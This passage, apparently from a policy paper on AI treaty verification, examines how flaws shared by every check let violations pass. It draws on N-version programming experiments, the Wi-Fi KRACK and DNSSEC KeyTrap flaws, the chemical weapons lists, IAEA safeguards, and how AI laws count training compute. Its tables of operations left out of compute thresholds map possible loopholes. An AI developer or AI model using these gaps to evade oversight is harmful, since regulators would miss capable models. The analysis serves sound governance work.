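where γ is the probability that all the outputs match even though at least one version has failed. If three versions fail independently on 10% of inputs and can only answer yes or no, all three are right 72.9% of the time and all three are wrong 0.1% of the time. The testers see a disagreement on the remaining 27% of inputs. If all three instead share a single flaw that affects the same 10% of inputs, their answers always match. Then γ equals 1 and P_D equals zero, however many inputs the testers try.

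Yes-or-no outputs also hide differences between mistakes. When two programs miscalculate an acceleration, they will often produce different wrong numbers, which alerts the testers. But two compliance tests that wrongly return "compliant" give the same answer even if they failed for unrelated reasons. Also publishing the calculated total of operations would make some of those mistakes visible, but would reduce secrecy somewhat.

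In *Simulating Specification Errors and Ambiguities in Systems Employing Design Diversity* (1997), Voas and Kassab deliberately inserted errors into five student-written versions of a traffic-light controller. To imitate a mistake in the specification, they changed the result of one internal calculation by the same amount in every version that performed it. They repeated this for each of eleven instructions in the specification and checked whether the majority vote changed.

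The vote changed in 23% of the cases where the unaltered versions had produced a majority. So a mistake common to all the versions often had no effect on the decision, presumably because later steps masked it. Errors in one instruction, for the eastbound red light, caused far more trouble than errors in the others. Drafters could test definitions similarly, by altering one term at a time and seeing which changes affect the most decisions. But Voas and Kassab called their system a toy example, and their method could not easily simulate an omission. Omissions matter most here, since the toy agreement fails because of operations that its definition leaves out.

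### Writing the specification more than once

If a shared specification is the weakness, an obvious response is to write several. In an early UCLA experiment, Kelly and Avizienis prepared three specifications for one task: one in plain English, one in a program design language called PDL, and one in a formal language called OBJ. They obtained 18 programs. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the average program failed on 27% of test inputs, and the average group of three failed on 20%.

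This small improvement is only weak evidence against using several specifications. Even if programs with a 27% failure rate failed independently, two or more out of three would fail on about 18% of inputs, so voting could not have helped much. The researchers also used only 100 test inputs, which they may have chosen for their difficulty.

PODS used two specifications for its three programs. Bishop, Esp and colleagues (1986) explain in *PODS* that one of the project's aims was to evaluate a specification language called X-SPEX. In a later review, Bishop concludes that fairly formal notations reduced omissions and ambiguities. He is less convinced by the routine use of several specifications, because their effect on common design faults is uncertain and they may not be equivalent. He expected engineers to choose one good method in practice unless they could prove mathematically that the specifications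 were equivalent.

Equivalent specifications matter in N-version programming because the versions have to produce matching outputs. If two specifications require different behaviour, correct programs will produce different outputs, and a vote cannot show which specification is right. But fully equivalent specifications permit and forbid exactly the same things. For example, translating the toy agreement's counting rule into a formal language would make it more precise but still leave out the operations spent on generating text.

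A second rule could catch the data-writing case only if it gave a different result there. It might test the finished model's abilities instead of counting operations. Kelly and Avizienis and the PODS teams wrote different descriptions of one intended program. They did not test whether two deliberately different rules could protect one purpose, so their results neither support nor rule out adding a second rule of this kind.

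### Programs written by coding agents

AI coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, have made these experiments much cheaper. In 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with five agent systems, 23 AI models and three programming languages. They gave each of the 69 combinations the original missile specification, word for word, and kept the 48 programs that passed 200 acceptance tests. They judged correctness against a new reference program, which they had checked with 82 separate tests.

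Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Changing the language or the agent did not remove the correlation between failures. More than half of the pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues applied it to all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups never failed. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, whose 10,469 failures account for 218 of the single-program mean of 387.

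The published averages also suggest why voting did not help more. No group failed more than 419 times. If 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, 5,406 groups would contain at least two of them and fail on all 419. The mean would then be 131 failures per group, which matches the reported figure. On this reading, a single program averages about 157 failures from the shared mistake and about 230 from all other mistakes. Voting nearly eliminated the failures from other mistakes but reduced those from the shared mistake only to 131. If more than half of the programs had shared the mistake, voting would have increased the number of failures from it.

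Ron and colleagues' own analysis of the faults does not support their claim that most of the errors trace back to weaknesses in the specification. The main mistake concerned two conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. These circles can be very different in size when the points are almost in a line. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle that passes through all of them has a radius of about 125. The specification was clear on this question, which has one right answer, and these programs got the geometry wrong.

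The analysis does identify one real ambiguity, in two other conditions where the specification didn't say which of two ways to measure an angle the program should use. The methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them give different answers when the angle is very close to a limit. Ron and colleagues describe most of the remaining faults as errors in the programs. Their claim may come from treating "hard" and "ambiguous" passages as one category. A hard passage may deserve a warning or a worked example, but a programmer who misapplies it has still departed from the text. They also acknowledge that their study measures faults relative to a fixed specification and a fixed reference program, so it has the same blind spot as the original.

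Nogueira and colleagues largely removed ambiguity from the start. They selected 224 programming-contest problems with precise statements, and excluded any that allowed several valid outputs. Twelve AI models wrote solutions in five languages, in response to three styles of instruction. After discarding programs that failed three basic tests, the researchers measured how much of the benefit expected from independence a majority vote delivered:

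$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{R_{\text{vote}} - R_{\text{single}}}{R_{\text{independent}} - R_{\text{single}}}$$

R is reliability, the proportion of problems solved without failing any test. It rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote among three and 0.91 for a vote among five. The table gives the effectiveness of different combinations.

| Programs in the vote | Effectiveness with three | Effectiveness with five |
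|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of instruction | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of instruction | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, but even then voting produced less than half the expected gain. The best pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, below the 0.98 that the strongest model reached alone. Failures were more strongly correlated on extreme inputs, such as those at the maximum permitted size.

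The researchers then examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. Programs that failed on different tests often contained the same underlying mistake. For one problem about connected values on a grid, 34 programs showed 16 patterns of failure, but most relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions and ignored how the values were arranged. Counting coincident failures can therefore understate how much programmers' reasoning has in common.

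The comparison with independence is somewhat strict because it assumes that every test within a category is equally hard. Some of the shortfall may come from a few difficult tests rather than from similar reasoning. Nogueira and colleagues also left out the largest frontier models, and stronger models might share fewer mistakes. They regard their problems as a best case for independence because the requirements for real software are vaguer and change over time. Because the problems are clearly defined, the results cannot show the effect of a flawed definition, but they do show that separate programs fail together even when the text is clear.

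### Which results bear on an agreement's definitions

The experiments by Knight and Leveson, Ron and colleagues, and Nogueira and colleagues are relevant to how verifiers might carry out a sound rule. For example, two groups that estimate training compute from power readings could make the same wrong assumption about how efficiently the chips ran, even if they never communicated. The experiments do not estimate how often the rule itself would be wrong.

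The KFK, PODS and second NASA experiments bear more directly on definitions. In each, flaws in the text that separate teams worked from led them to write faulty programs, and in KFK most of those flaws survived acceptance testing. The NASA, UCLA and Iowa/Rockwell studies are also good evidence that drafters can find and remove ambiguities. But the researchers could recognise a fault because they knew what the program was for and could decide what the text should have required. Parties to an agreement may disagree about its purpose, or may have accepted a vague definition because they could not agree on a stricter one.

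None of these experiments measured how often a clear specification permits something its authors wanted to prevent. The mistakes they studied were also all accidental, made by programmers who had nothing to gain from a gap in the specification.

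## Cases where every check followed the same flawed text

Standards and treaties offer evidence from real use, where many organisations have applied the same text for decades and some people stood to gain from its flaws. Flaws in two internet standards and two arms-control treaties persisted for years, even though the checks worked as their designers intended.

### A Wi-Fi standard with a security proof

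The WPA2 protocol has encrypted most Wi-Fi traffic since the mid-2000s. It is part of IEEE 802.11, a standard of more than three thousand pages that manufacturers follow so that any laptop can connect to any router. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router, called the four-way handshake, to agree on a fresh secret key. The device then encrypts each packet using the key and a counter. It must never use the same counter value twice with the same key, because an eavesdropper could use the repetition to decrypt traffic.

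Radio links lose messages, so a router that gets no reply to the third handshake message sends it again. A device that had already installed the key would then install it again, which reset the counter. The standard did not forbid resetting the counter of a key already in use, and an attacker within radio range could exploit that.

Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published the flaw in October 2017. Vanhoef says he noticed it while rereading one operating system's code and wondering what would happen if the function that installs a key ran twice. CERT Coordination Center's *Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA) handshake traffic can be manipulated* (2017) places the flaw in the standard, so that "any correct implementation is likely affected". It lists Apple, Cisco, Google and Intel among the affected vendors, although their engineers had built their products separately.

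The handshake even had a security proof. He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005), in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, had set out to prove that the two sides authenticate each other and end up with a fresh secret key. Other researchers had proved the encryption methods secure, on a condition:

$$\text{secret key} \;\wedge\; \text{no repeated counter value} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{protected traffic}$$

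The handshake proof showed that the key was secret. Nobody had proved that the counter never repeats, and it could repeat on devices that followed the standard. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post on a cryptography blog, concludes that researchers had examined the handshake and the encryption closely, but apparently never the combination of the two.

Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, identify three simplifications in the 2005 work, any one of which was enough to hide the flaw:

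- He and colleagues did not model the properties of the encryption that uses the key.
- They included only one of the counters, the one for keys that a whole group of devices shares, and took it to increase always. In devices that follow the standard, it doesn't.
- They treated each handshake as a single straight run of steps, which left out the repetitions that reset a counter.

The theorem about the handshake seems to be correct. The error lay in what people took it to establish.

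Product certification did not expose the flaw either. The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group that certifies devices, began to require a test for it only after the disclosure, according to its *Security Update October 2017* (2017). The group attributed the problem to "some Wi-Fi devices" and knew of no malicious use. CERT's diagnosis fits the later history better, since the IEEE changed the standard. But the standard was also badly organised. According to the blog post, it did not formally describe the handshake's states, and programmers had to work from pseudocode scattered through the document.

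Some products escaped the main attack because they departed from the standard. In a reply to a reader, the blog post's author notes that Apple's iOS and Microsoft's Windows rejected the improper installation message. They were still vulnerable to some related flaws, and Apple later patched iOS against a version that affects group keys. Android 6, by contrast, had an additional mistake that replaced the key with zeros. Products had therefore handled the repeated message differently all along, and anyone who had compared them and asked why might have found the flaw years earlier.

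Traffic with a second layer of encryption was also safer. Most secure websites use TLS, a protocol with its own specification, so a fault in the Wi-Fi handshake does not remove that protection.

The repair took several attempts. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures and argued informally that they would work, and the IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found new variants of the attack that bypassed both. They proposed further measures, and the IEEE added new countermeasures to its draft standard. Cremers and colleagues then built a model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks and used the program Tamarin to search it for others. They proved that two of the proposed rules are enough to keep the keys secret and the handshake authentic: a device must not reset the counter of an installed key, and it must delete the group key before entering a power-saving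 mode.

Their proof has stated limits too. It does not settle whether a device can still be made to reinstall a group key, and it does not cover mistakes in individual products. Wi-Fi's designers introduced WPA3 in 2018 to improve on WPA2. *What a Mesh* (2026) reports a formal analysis of WPA3's authentication protocol that found previously unrecognised vulnerabilities in a version of the specification that already included earlier patches.

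### A DNSSEC rule that asked for too much work

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that a resolver, the server that looks up names for users, can reject forged answers. Its designers worried that small configuration errors would make genuine sites unreachable, so they required a resolver to test every key that might match a signature until one works. Since 2013 the standard has also recommended trying every signature.

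The DNSSEC rules set no limit on the total number of signature checks. With k possible keys and s signatures, a resolver might have to make up to k × s checks before it could reject an answer. In *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail*, Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker could exploit this flaw, which they named KeyTrap, to stall a resolver with a single answer. The delay ranged from two seconds to about 16 hours, depending on the software.

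Every tested product that validates DNSSEC signatures was vulnerable, including four public services run by Cloudflare, Google, OpenDNS and Quad9. A few smaller tools borrowed their validation code from others on the list, so the number of products somewhat overstates the number of independent failures. But separate teams built the major resolvers, and all of them had followed the standard. The requirement to try every key dates from 1999, and BIND, one of the most widely used resolvers, had followed it since 2000.

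Some specialists had come close to the problem by pointing out that different keys can carry the same identifying tag, and one student project had looked for a way to exploit this. Vendors did not regard it as a practical threat because no one had demonstrated a working attack. Heftrig and colleagues say the flaw took so long to find because it arises from several requirements in combination. Each requirement has a sensible purpose, and a reviewer who read them one at a time would have found little to object to.

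The original 1987 DNS standard advised programmers to limit the work a request can cause, even when data is misconfigured. Following that general advice would have prevented KeyTrap, but the developers who wrote the validation code followed a later, more specific instruction to try everything. Anyone who hopes that a clause stating the general purpose of AI rules will make up for a bad definition has to explain why inspectors would not also follow the more specific text.

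As with Wi-Fi, some products had accidental protection. Three resolvers limited the size of the messages or key sets they would hold, which shortened the delay. The developers of Knot, one of the three, regarded its limit as a bug and removed it in the release that fixed KeyTrap.

Heftrig and colleagues told vendors about the flaw privately in November 2023 and worked with them on patches, but found ways around several of them. The final patches keep a resolver answering other users during an attack but do not remove the extra load. A complete repair would require changing the design, because operators have legitimate reasons to publish several keys at once, for instance while replacing an old one.

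Progress on the standard has been slower. *Collision Free Keytags for DNSSEC* (Andrews, Huque and Thessalonikefs, 2025) proposed amending two of the documents that define DNSSEC, but its page at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) lists it as expired. Meanwhile, resolver developers have patched the shared flaw by setting their own limits, which are undocumented and differ between products. In a July 2025 exchange on the IETF's mailing list, *Collision Free Key Tags for DNSSEC draft*, Philip Homburg complains that these limits are arbitrary and that the operators who publish signed records mostly don't know them.

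### Disagreement gives a warning that agreement does not

Researchers have also studied standards that leave programmers without a clear instruction. In September 2026, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, examined specifications for 5G mobile networks. They looked for situations in which a valid message can arrive but the text does not settle what the receiver should do. For a message m that arrives in state s, they write Δ(s, m) for the set of next states that the specification allows, and call the case underspecified if

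$$|\Delta(s,m)| = 0 \quad \text{or} \quad |\Delta(s,m)| \geq 2$$

In the first situation the text doesn't address the question, and in the second it can be read in several incompatible ways. In both, programmers have to choose for themselves.

AI language models used this definition to search 36 procedures for problems. One model proposed 197 problems, and two experts and a review of existing code supported 185 of them. The researchers then tested findings from all three models on two separately built 5G programs, OpenAirInterface and srsRAN. The programs behaved differently in 60 cases, and in 32 of these they took conflicting actions, such as one accepting a message that the other rejected.

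In one case, an instruction to end several of a phone's data sessions lists one that has already ended. OpenAirInterface ignores the outdated entry, ends the other sessions and keeps the phone connected. srsRAN rejects the instruction and disconnects the phone completely. An engineer who runs both programs will see that something is wrong and can trace the difference to the missing rule.

If a rule allows exactly one outcome, the case counts as well specified, however harmful that outcome is. Dang and colleagues exclude erroneous rules from their search for this reason. DNSSEC's requirement to try every key would pass their test, and two resolvers that obeyed it would agree.

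Implementers sometimes interpret an ambiguous standard the same way. The DNSSEC standard is unclear about how thoroughly a resolver must check one type of record that links a domain to its parent. Heftrig and colleagues found that all the resolvers they tested checked these records exhaustively, which exposed them all to a variant of the attack.

Omissions also affect treaties and protocols differently. Inspectors will normally treat conduct as permitted if an arms-control treaty has no rule about it, so every verification layer passes it. When a 5G protocol has no instruction for a message, programmers will often invent different responses, because the program must still do something.

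Drafters could use AI models to search for omissions, but would need to sort the results. When Dang and colleagues gave whole specifications to two frontier models without their structured method, the models reported 530 problems, of which 244 were genuine. Another 185 were choices the standard's writers had left open on purpose. Treaty negotiators also leave things out deliberately, sometimes for reasons they cannot tell each other.

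### Chemical weapons that were banned but unlisted

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 parties, defines chemical weapons by purpose. Under its general-purpose criterion, every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use, such as medicine, industry or research into protection, and its type and quantity fit that use. The ban therefore also covers chemicals invented after the negotiations ended.

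Because inspectors cannot check intentions at every chemical plant, the treaty's routine verification relies on three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with little use except as weapons. States must declare most facilities that work with Schedule 1 chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit them. A separate category covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, but only above thresholds of 30 or 200 tonnes a year, far more than a nerve-agent laboratory would produce.

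The original Schedule 1 omitted the Novichoks, several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but did not try to include them because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of weapon to other countries.

For more than two decades, routine checks could work correctly and still miss Novichok agents. A laboratory that made small amounts of a Novichok for protective research did not have to declare that work under Schedule 1, so inspectors had no reason to visit. Russia, which denies having researched or produced the agents, destroyed its declared stockpile of chemical weapons under OPCW supervision. Inspectors could confirm that Russia had destroyed what it declared, which was all the procedure required.

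Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published the structures of several Novichoks in a memoir about ten years before governments amended the lists. They acted only after an attack in March 2018, when someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that summer after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent. Britain accused Russia of the attack and of failing for years to declare its development programme, and Russia rejected the accusations.

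At Britain's request, an OPCW team took samples, and several laboratories independently confirmed the chemical's identity. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, notes that the OPCW report identified the substance by its molecular structure and never called it a Novichok. So the laboratories could recognise an unlisted agent once investigators had brought them a sample.

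The reference data for inspections had much the same gap as the lists. OPCW inspectors analysing a sample on site compare it with approved entries in the organisation's Central Analytical Database. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz were still urging the OPCW to update this database and to train and equip inspectors to test for Novichoks. Kelle cites decisions from March 2021, three years after the attack, and March 2022 that added the newly listed chemicals. Before these additions, even an inspector who visited the right laboratory might have lacked the data to identify what was there.

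The lists themselves took 27 months to change. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two Novichok families. Russia objected and made its own proposal, which included carbamates, a different class of nerve agents that the United States had once researched. Russia dropped one disputed group of chemicals, and in November 2019 the parties adopted both proposals by consensus. This first amendment to the lists since the treaty began took effect on 7 June 2020. Guidance from OPCW (2020) explains how it changed states' duties to declare facilities and accept inspections.

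The amendment left some gaps. One of the new entries covers a single compound, so a chemist could make a close relative that is unlisted. Costanzi and Koblentz point to another Novichok family and many carbamates that also remain unlisted. States also do not have to declare facilities they dismantled before the new rules took effect. A month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish its former research centre at Shikhany, and this exemption could have spared it from declaring the site.

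Within weeks, in August 2020, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW reported in October that the substance in his blood resembled two of the newly listed groups but was not itself on the list.

Kelle concludes that any list will be an imperfect way to apply a general ban, and he recommends that the parties reaffirm and clarify the general-purpose criterion. After Salisbury, the criterion gave governments grounds to act once they had evidence, because nobody could argue that an unlisted nerve agent was a lawful weapon. But a ban by purpose does not identify which buildings to inspect, so the lists still determined where inspectors routinely looked for evidence. The treaty also lets a party demand an inspection of any site in another party's territory, whether or not listed chemicals are involved, but no party had done so by 2018. Britain did not invoke the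 treaty's formal clarification procedure against Russia either.

### Nuclear inspectors and undeclared sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Under the standard agreement it adopted in the early 1970s, a country declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors then check the country's accounts using their own measurements, seals and cameras.

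The agreement applies to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not. In practice, inspectors mainly checked that declared material was still where it should be. On routine visits they had access only to agreed "strategic points" inside declared facilities. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this power to look for a secret programme.

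In Iraq, this practice missed a nuclear weapons programme. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre, and found the declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on the programme in other buildings there and at sites Iraq had never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access. They found equipment for enriching uranium, a step towards making it usable in a bomb, and that July Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme.

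Iraq hid much of this in breach of its safeguards agreement. It had processed uranium that it was obliged to declare, and the IAEA's Board of Governors found that it had violated the agreement. Iraqi scientists had also irradiated undeclared uranium in a reactor that inspectors visited. A better definition would not have stopped a government willing to lie about its material. More intrusive inspections might have detected the violations, so the case is a good argument for additional layers.

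The rule on new plants had a real gap. Under the safeguards agreement, states must provide design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new facility. The standard text of the detailed arrangements, which dates from 1976, set the deadline at normally no later than 180 days before the material was due to arrive. Because an enrichment plant takes years to build, a state could put up the buildings and install most of the machinery before it had to tell the IAEA that the plant existed. The drafters had tied the duty to the arrival of nuclear material because their system was designed to account for material, but a state could make a great deal of progress toward being able to build a bomb quickly before any material arrived.

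In February 1992 the Board changed the standard rule to require states to supply preliminary design information as soon as they decided to build a plant or authorised its construction. The Board also reaffirmed that the IAEA could carry out special inspections. A year later the agency asked for one in North Korea, after its measurements contradicted the country's declaration. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

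The larger reform was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must describe activities that involve no nuclear material, including some research on the nuclear fuel cycle and the manufacture of parts for centrifuges, the machines that most countries use to enrich uranium. They must also describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can take environmental samples that reveal traces of past work. The protocol gives inspectors new kinds of information as well as more checks on the old kind. But states still only have to declare manufacturing activities that appear on a list, and each state decides whether to accept the protocol.

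The 180-day rule also stayed in force for some states for a while after it was replaced, because each state had to agree to the change. Iran had not agreed by August 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building a large enrichment plant at Natanz. Under the old rule, Iran did not yet have to report the plant because no nuclear material had reached it. The IAEA did find in 2003 that Iran had breached other obligations by failing to report uranium imported in 1991 and secretly testing centrifuges with uranium gas.

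Iran accepted the new rule in February 2003. In March 2007, after the Security Council had imposed sanctions, it announced it would return to the old one. The IAEA replied that a state could not change the arrangements alone. In March 2009 the agency's legal adviser told the Board that Iran's conduct was inconsistent with those arrangements. But the IAEA had long accepted the old rule as a proper way to apply the safeguards agreement, so he found it difficult to conclude that following it breached the agreement itself.

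In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about a second enrichment plant, built into a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Western intelligence agencies already knew about it. Iran said it had begun construction in the second half of 2007 and had reported the plant earlier than the 180-day rule required. The IAEA had information that design work had started in 2006, when Iran still accepted the new rule. If Iran had decided to build the plant by then, it had broken its obligations even on its own view of the law. In February 2021 Iran again stopped applying the new rule, and the IAEA again objected.

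Drafters of AI agreements will face a similar choice about when a data centre becomes reportable, since a party can finish most of the work of building one before the first chip runs.

### Which conduct was a breach

Secrecy and bad intentions do not make conduct a breach. The table separates what each text prohibited from what routine inspectors could see.

| Conduct | Did the text forbid it? | Why routine checks did not cover it |
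|---|---|---|
| Attacking someone with a Novichok in 2018 | Yes, under the general-purpose criterion | Inspectors investigate an attack only on request |
| Making small amounts of a Novichok for protective research before June 2020 | No | The agent was not on a list, so the state had no Schedule 1 duty to declare the work |
| Processing undeclared uranium in Iraq before 1991 | Yes | Inspectors visited only agreed points at declared facilities |
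| Building an enrichment plant more than 180 days before material was due, under the old rule | No | The duty to report had not begun |
| Making centrifuge parts in a state without the Additional Protocol | No | The work involved no nuclear material |
| Not reporting Fordow between 2007 and 2009 | Disputed | Iran and the IAEA disagreed about which rule applied |

Only some of the permitted conduct amounts to a shared specification loophole. Protective research on a nerve agent may be harmless, and a government may build an enrichment plant to fuel power stations. The gaps in the rules matter because they leave inspectors unaware of facilities that a state could later use to make weapons. They can also hide a breach, as the undeclared buildings in the split-site case would under the toy agreement. A state that secretly developed Novichoks as weapons would violate the CWC, but the violation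 was much harder to find when the lists omitted those agents.

The cases also differ in how much the checks depended on the text. Wi-Fi and DNSSEC engineers built their products directly from the flawed standards, so every failure followed from the text. The treaties, by contrast, had sources of information that did not depend on their lists or declarations. Mirzayanov's memoir, the exiled Iranian group and national intelligence revealed undeclared activity. But detection alone did not correct the lists, which governments left unchanged for some twenty years after learning about the Novichoks.

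### Why four cases cannot give a rate

These four cases show that capable, well-funded institutions can apply a flawed text correctly for years. In each case, one can identify the missing or mistaken rule and trace its effect on separate checks. The cases are stronger evidence than the toy agreement because nobody invented their texts to make a point.

These four cases provide almost no evidence of how common such flaws are. All four became well known because something went wrong, so choosing cases for that reason yields only failures. Most rules in the same documents may have worked well, but researchers rarely write papers about definitions that caused no trouble. To estimate a rate, a researcher would need a sample of standards or treaty rules chosen without regard to how they turned out, and a way to recognise the flawed ones.

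Counting known failures could also give too low a figure. The DNSSEC requirement was about 24 years old when Heftrig and colleagues reported its danger, and the Wi-Fi flaw had been in the standard for 13 years. A 2010 count of known flaws in those standards would have missed both. Dang and colleagues could not estimate what share of the 5G specifications' ambiguities they had found, because no complete list exists for comparison.

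The technical cases may make discovery look easier than it would be under an AI agreement. Researchers could buy the products, read much of the code and run harmless tests in their own laboratories. A state's AI facilities would be closed to them, and the secrecy that protects model weights would also hide many signs of a loophole. But treaty parties would have a strong interest in studying how their rivals might use the text, and they could start before signing it. These four histories don't show which effect would be larger.

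## Legal texts: which operations count as training compute

No AI agreement has been in use long enough to have a record like those of Wi-Fi or the chemical weapons lists. But AI laws in the European Union, California and New York already contain the kind of definition that the toy agreement needs. Each identifies the most advanced models by the number of operations used to train them, but they do not all count the same operations. Comparing their wording shows what each rule permits, though not whether any developer has done what it permits.

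### Where a project's operations go

Training involves several kinds of work. After pre-training a model, developers usually fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, selected set of examples. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some of the training text may be synthetic data, written by an existing model. Developers also start runs that they later discard.

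For a typical language model with P weights, trained on D tokens (words or parts of words), the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation:

$$C \approx 6PD$$

About 2PD of these operations run the model forwards to produce an output, and the other 4PD work backwards to calculate how each weight should change. Generating text needs only the forward part, or about 2P operations per token. Training uses about 6P per token, but a developer may discard much of the text it generates. If it generates ten tokens for every one it keeps, and the models are the same size, it uses 20P operations on generation for every 6P on training. A rule that counts only training would then miss about three quarters of the operations.

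Chips also repeat some calculations. Storing every intermediate result takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete these results and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the total from 6PD to about 8PD. A run of 8 × 10^25 operations under the 6PD formula would then involve almost 1.07 × 10^26 on the chips, so counting repeats can put it over the toy agreement's limit.

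### What the European rules count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most capable once the "cumulative" computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and imposes extra duties on its developer. Under a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, this total includes computation for work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

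The Commission's guidelines on what to count are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it should count the operations used to generate all 100. If it builds on existing weights, it should also count the operations used to train them. The guidelines do not mention outputs generated for reinforcement learning, but the general rule probably covers them.

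Developers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and other diagnostic work that does not improve the model;
- research and failed experiments that help only through what people learn from them;
- training a teacher model for distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs in reinforcement learning;
- recalculating intermediate results to save memory.

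For models below the most capable class, the same guidelines define training compute much more narrowly, as only the operations that contribute directly to updating the model's weights. This is close to the toy agreement's rule.

The EU amended the Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary since updated. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the Commission's text described here. The date could be a mistake or refer to a revised version.

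### What the American rules count

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" (text from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes computing for the original training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" to an earlier model. "Computing for" reinforcement learning probably includes the computing used to generate outputs, because the weight updates depend on those outputs.

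SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, teacher models, discarded runs or repeated calculations. A regulator could argue that generating synthetic training data is part of the computing for the original run. A developer could reply that the legislators listed the additions they wanted and did not include this one.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally used a different rule. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from such a model at a computing cost above $5 million.

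In March 2026 Hochul signed an amended version that takes effect in January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment removed the distillation provision and copied California's definition almost word for word. The text on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page has the same counting rule as SB 53. Companies now have one definition to follow instead of two. But any gap in California's wording is also a gap in New York's, so both regulators could apply their laws correctly and miss the same model. The amendment also removed the Act's protections for employees who report safety concerns, and employees are among the people most likely to notice such a gap.

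US Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and since rescinded, used the same limit of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations but did not define which operations counted. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) conclude in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the order's treatment of fine-tuning was unclear. Epoch AI reads the order as counting pre-training and all later training of the model, but not synthetic data.

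*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) summarizes a 2024 brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. According to the paper, the Forum recommends counting only end-to-end training, leaving out repeated calculations and discarded branches of development, and letting the method vary with context. Counting only end-to-end training would seem to exclude training a teacher model, and perhaps generating synthetic data. The summary does not cover the Forum's position on fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or integer arithmetic.

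The table compares the legal texts.

| Operations | EU Act and guidelines | California and New York | US order 14110 (rescinded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Weight updates in reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Outputs generated for reinforcement learning | Probably | Probably | Unclear |
| Synthetic data | Yes, if private | Not named | Not named |
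| Training a teacher model | No | Not named | Not named |
| Discarded runs | No, if they only taught people something | Not named | Not named |
| Repeated calculations | No | Not named | Not named |
| Integer arithmetic | Not named | Yes | Yes |

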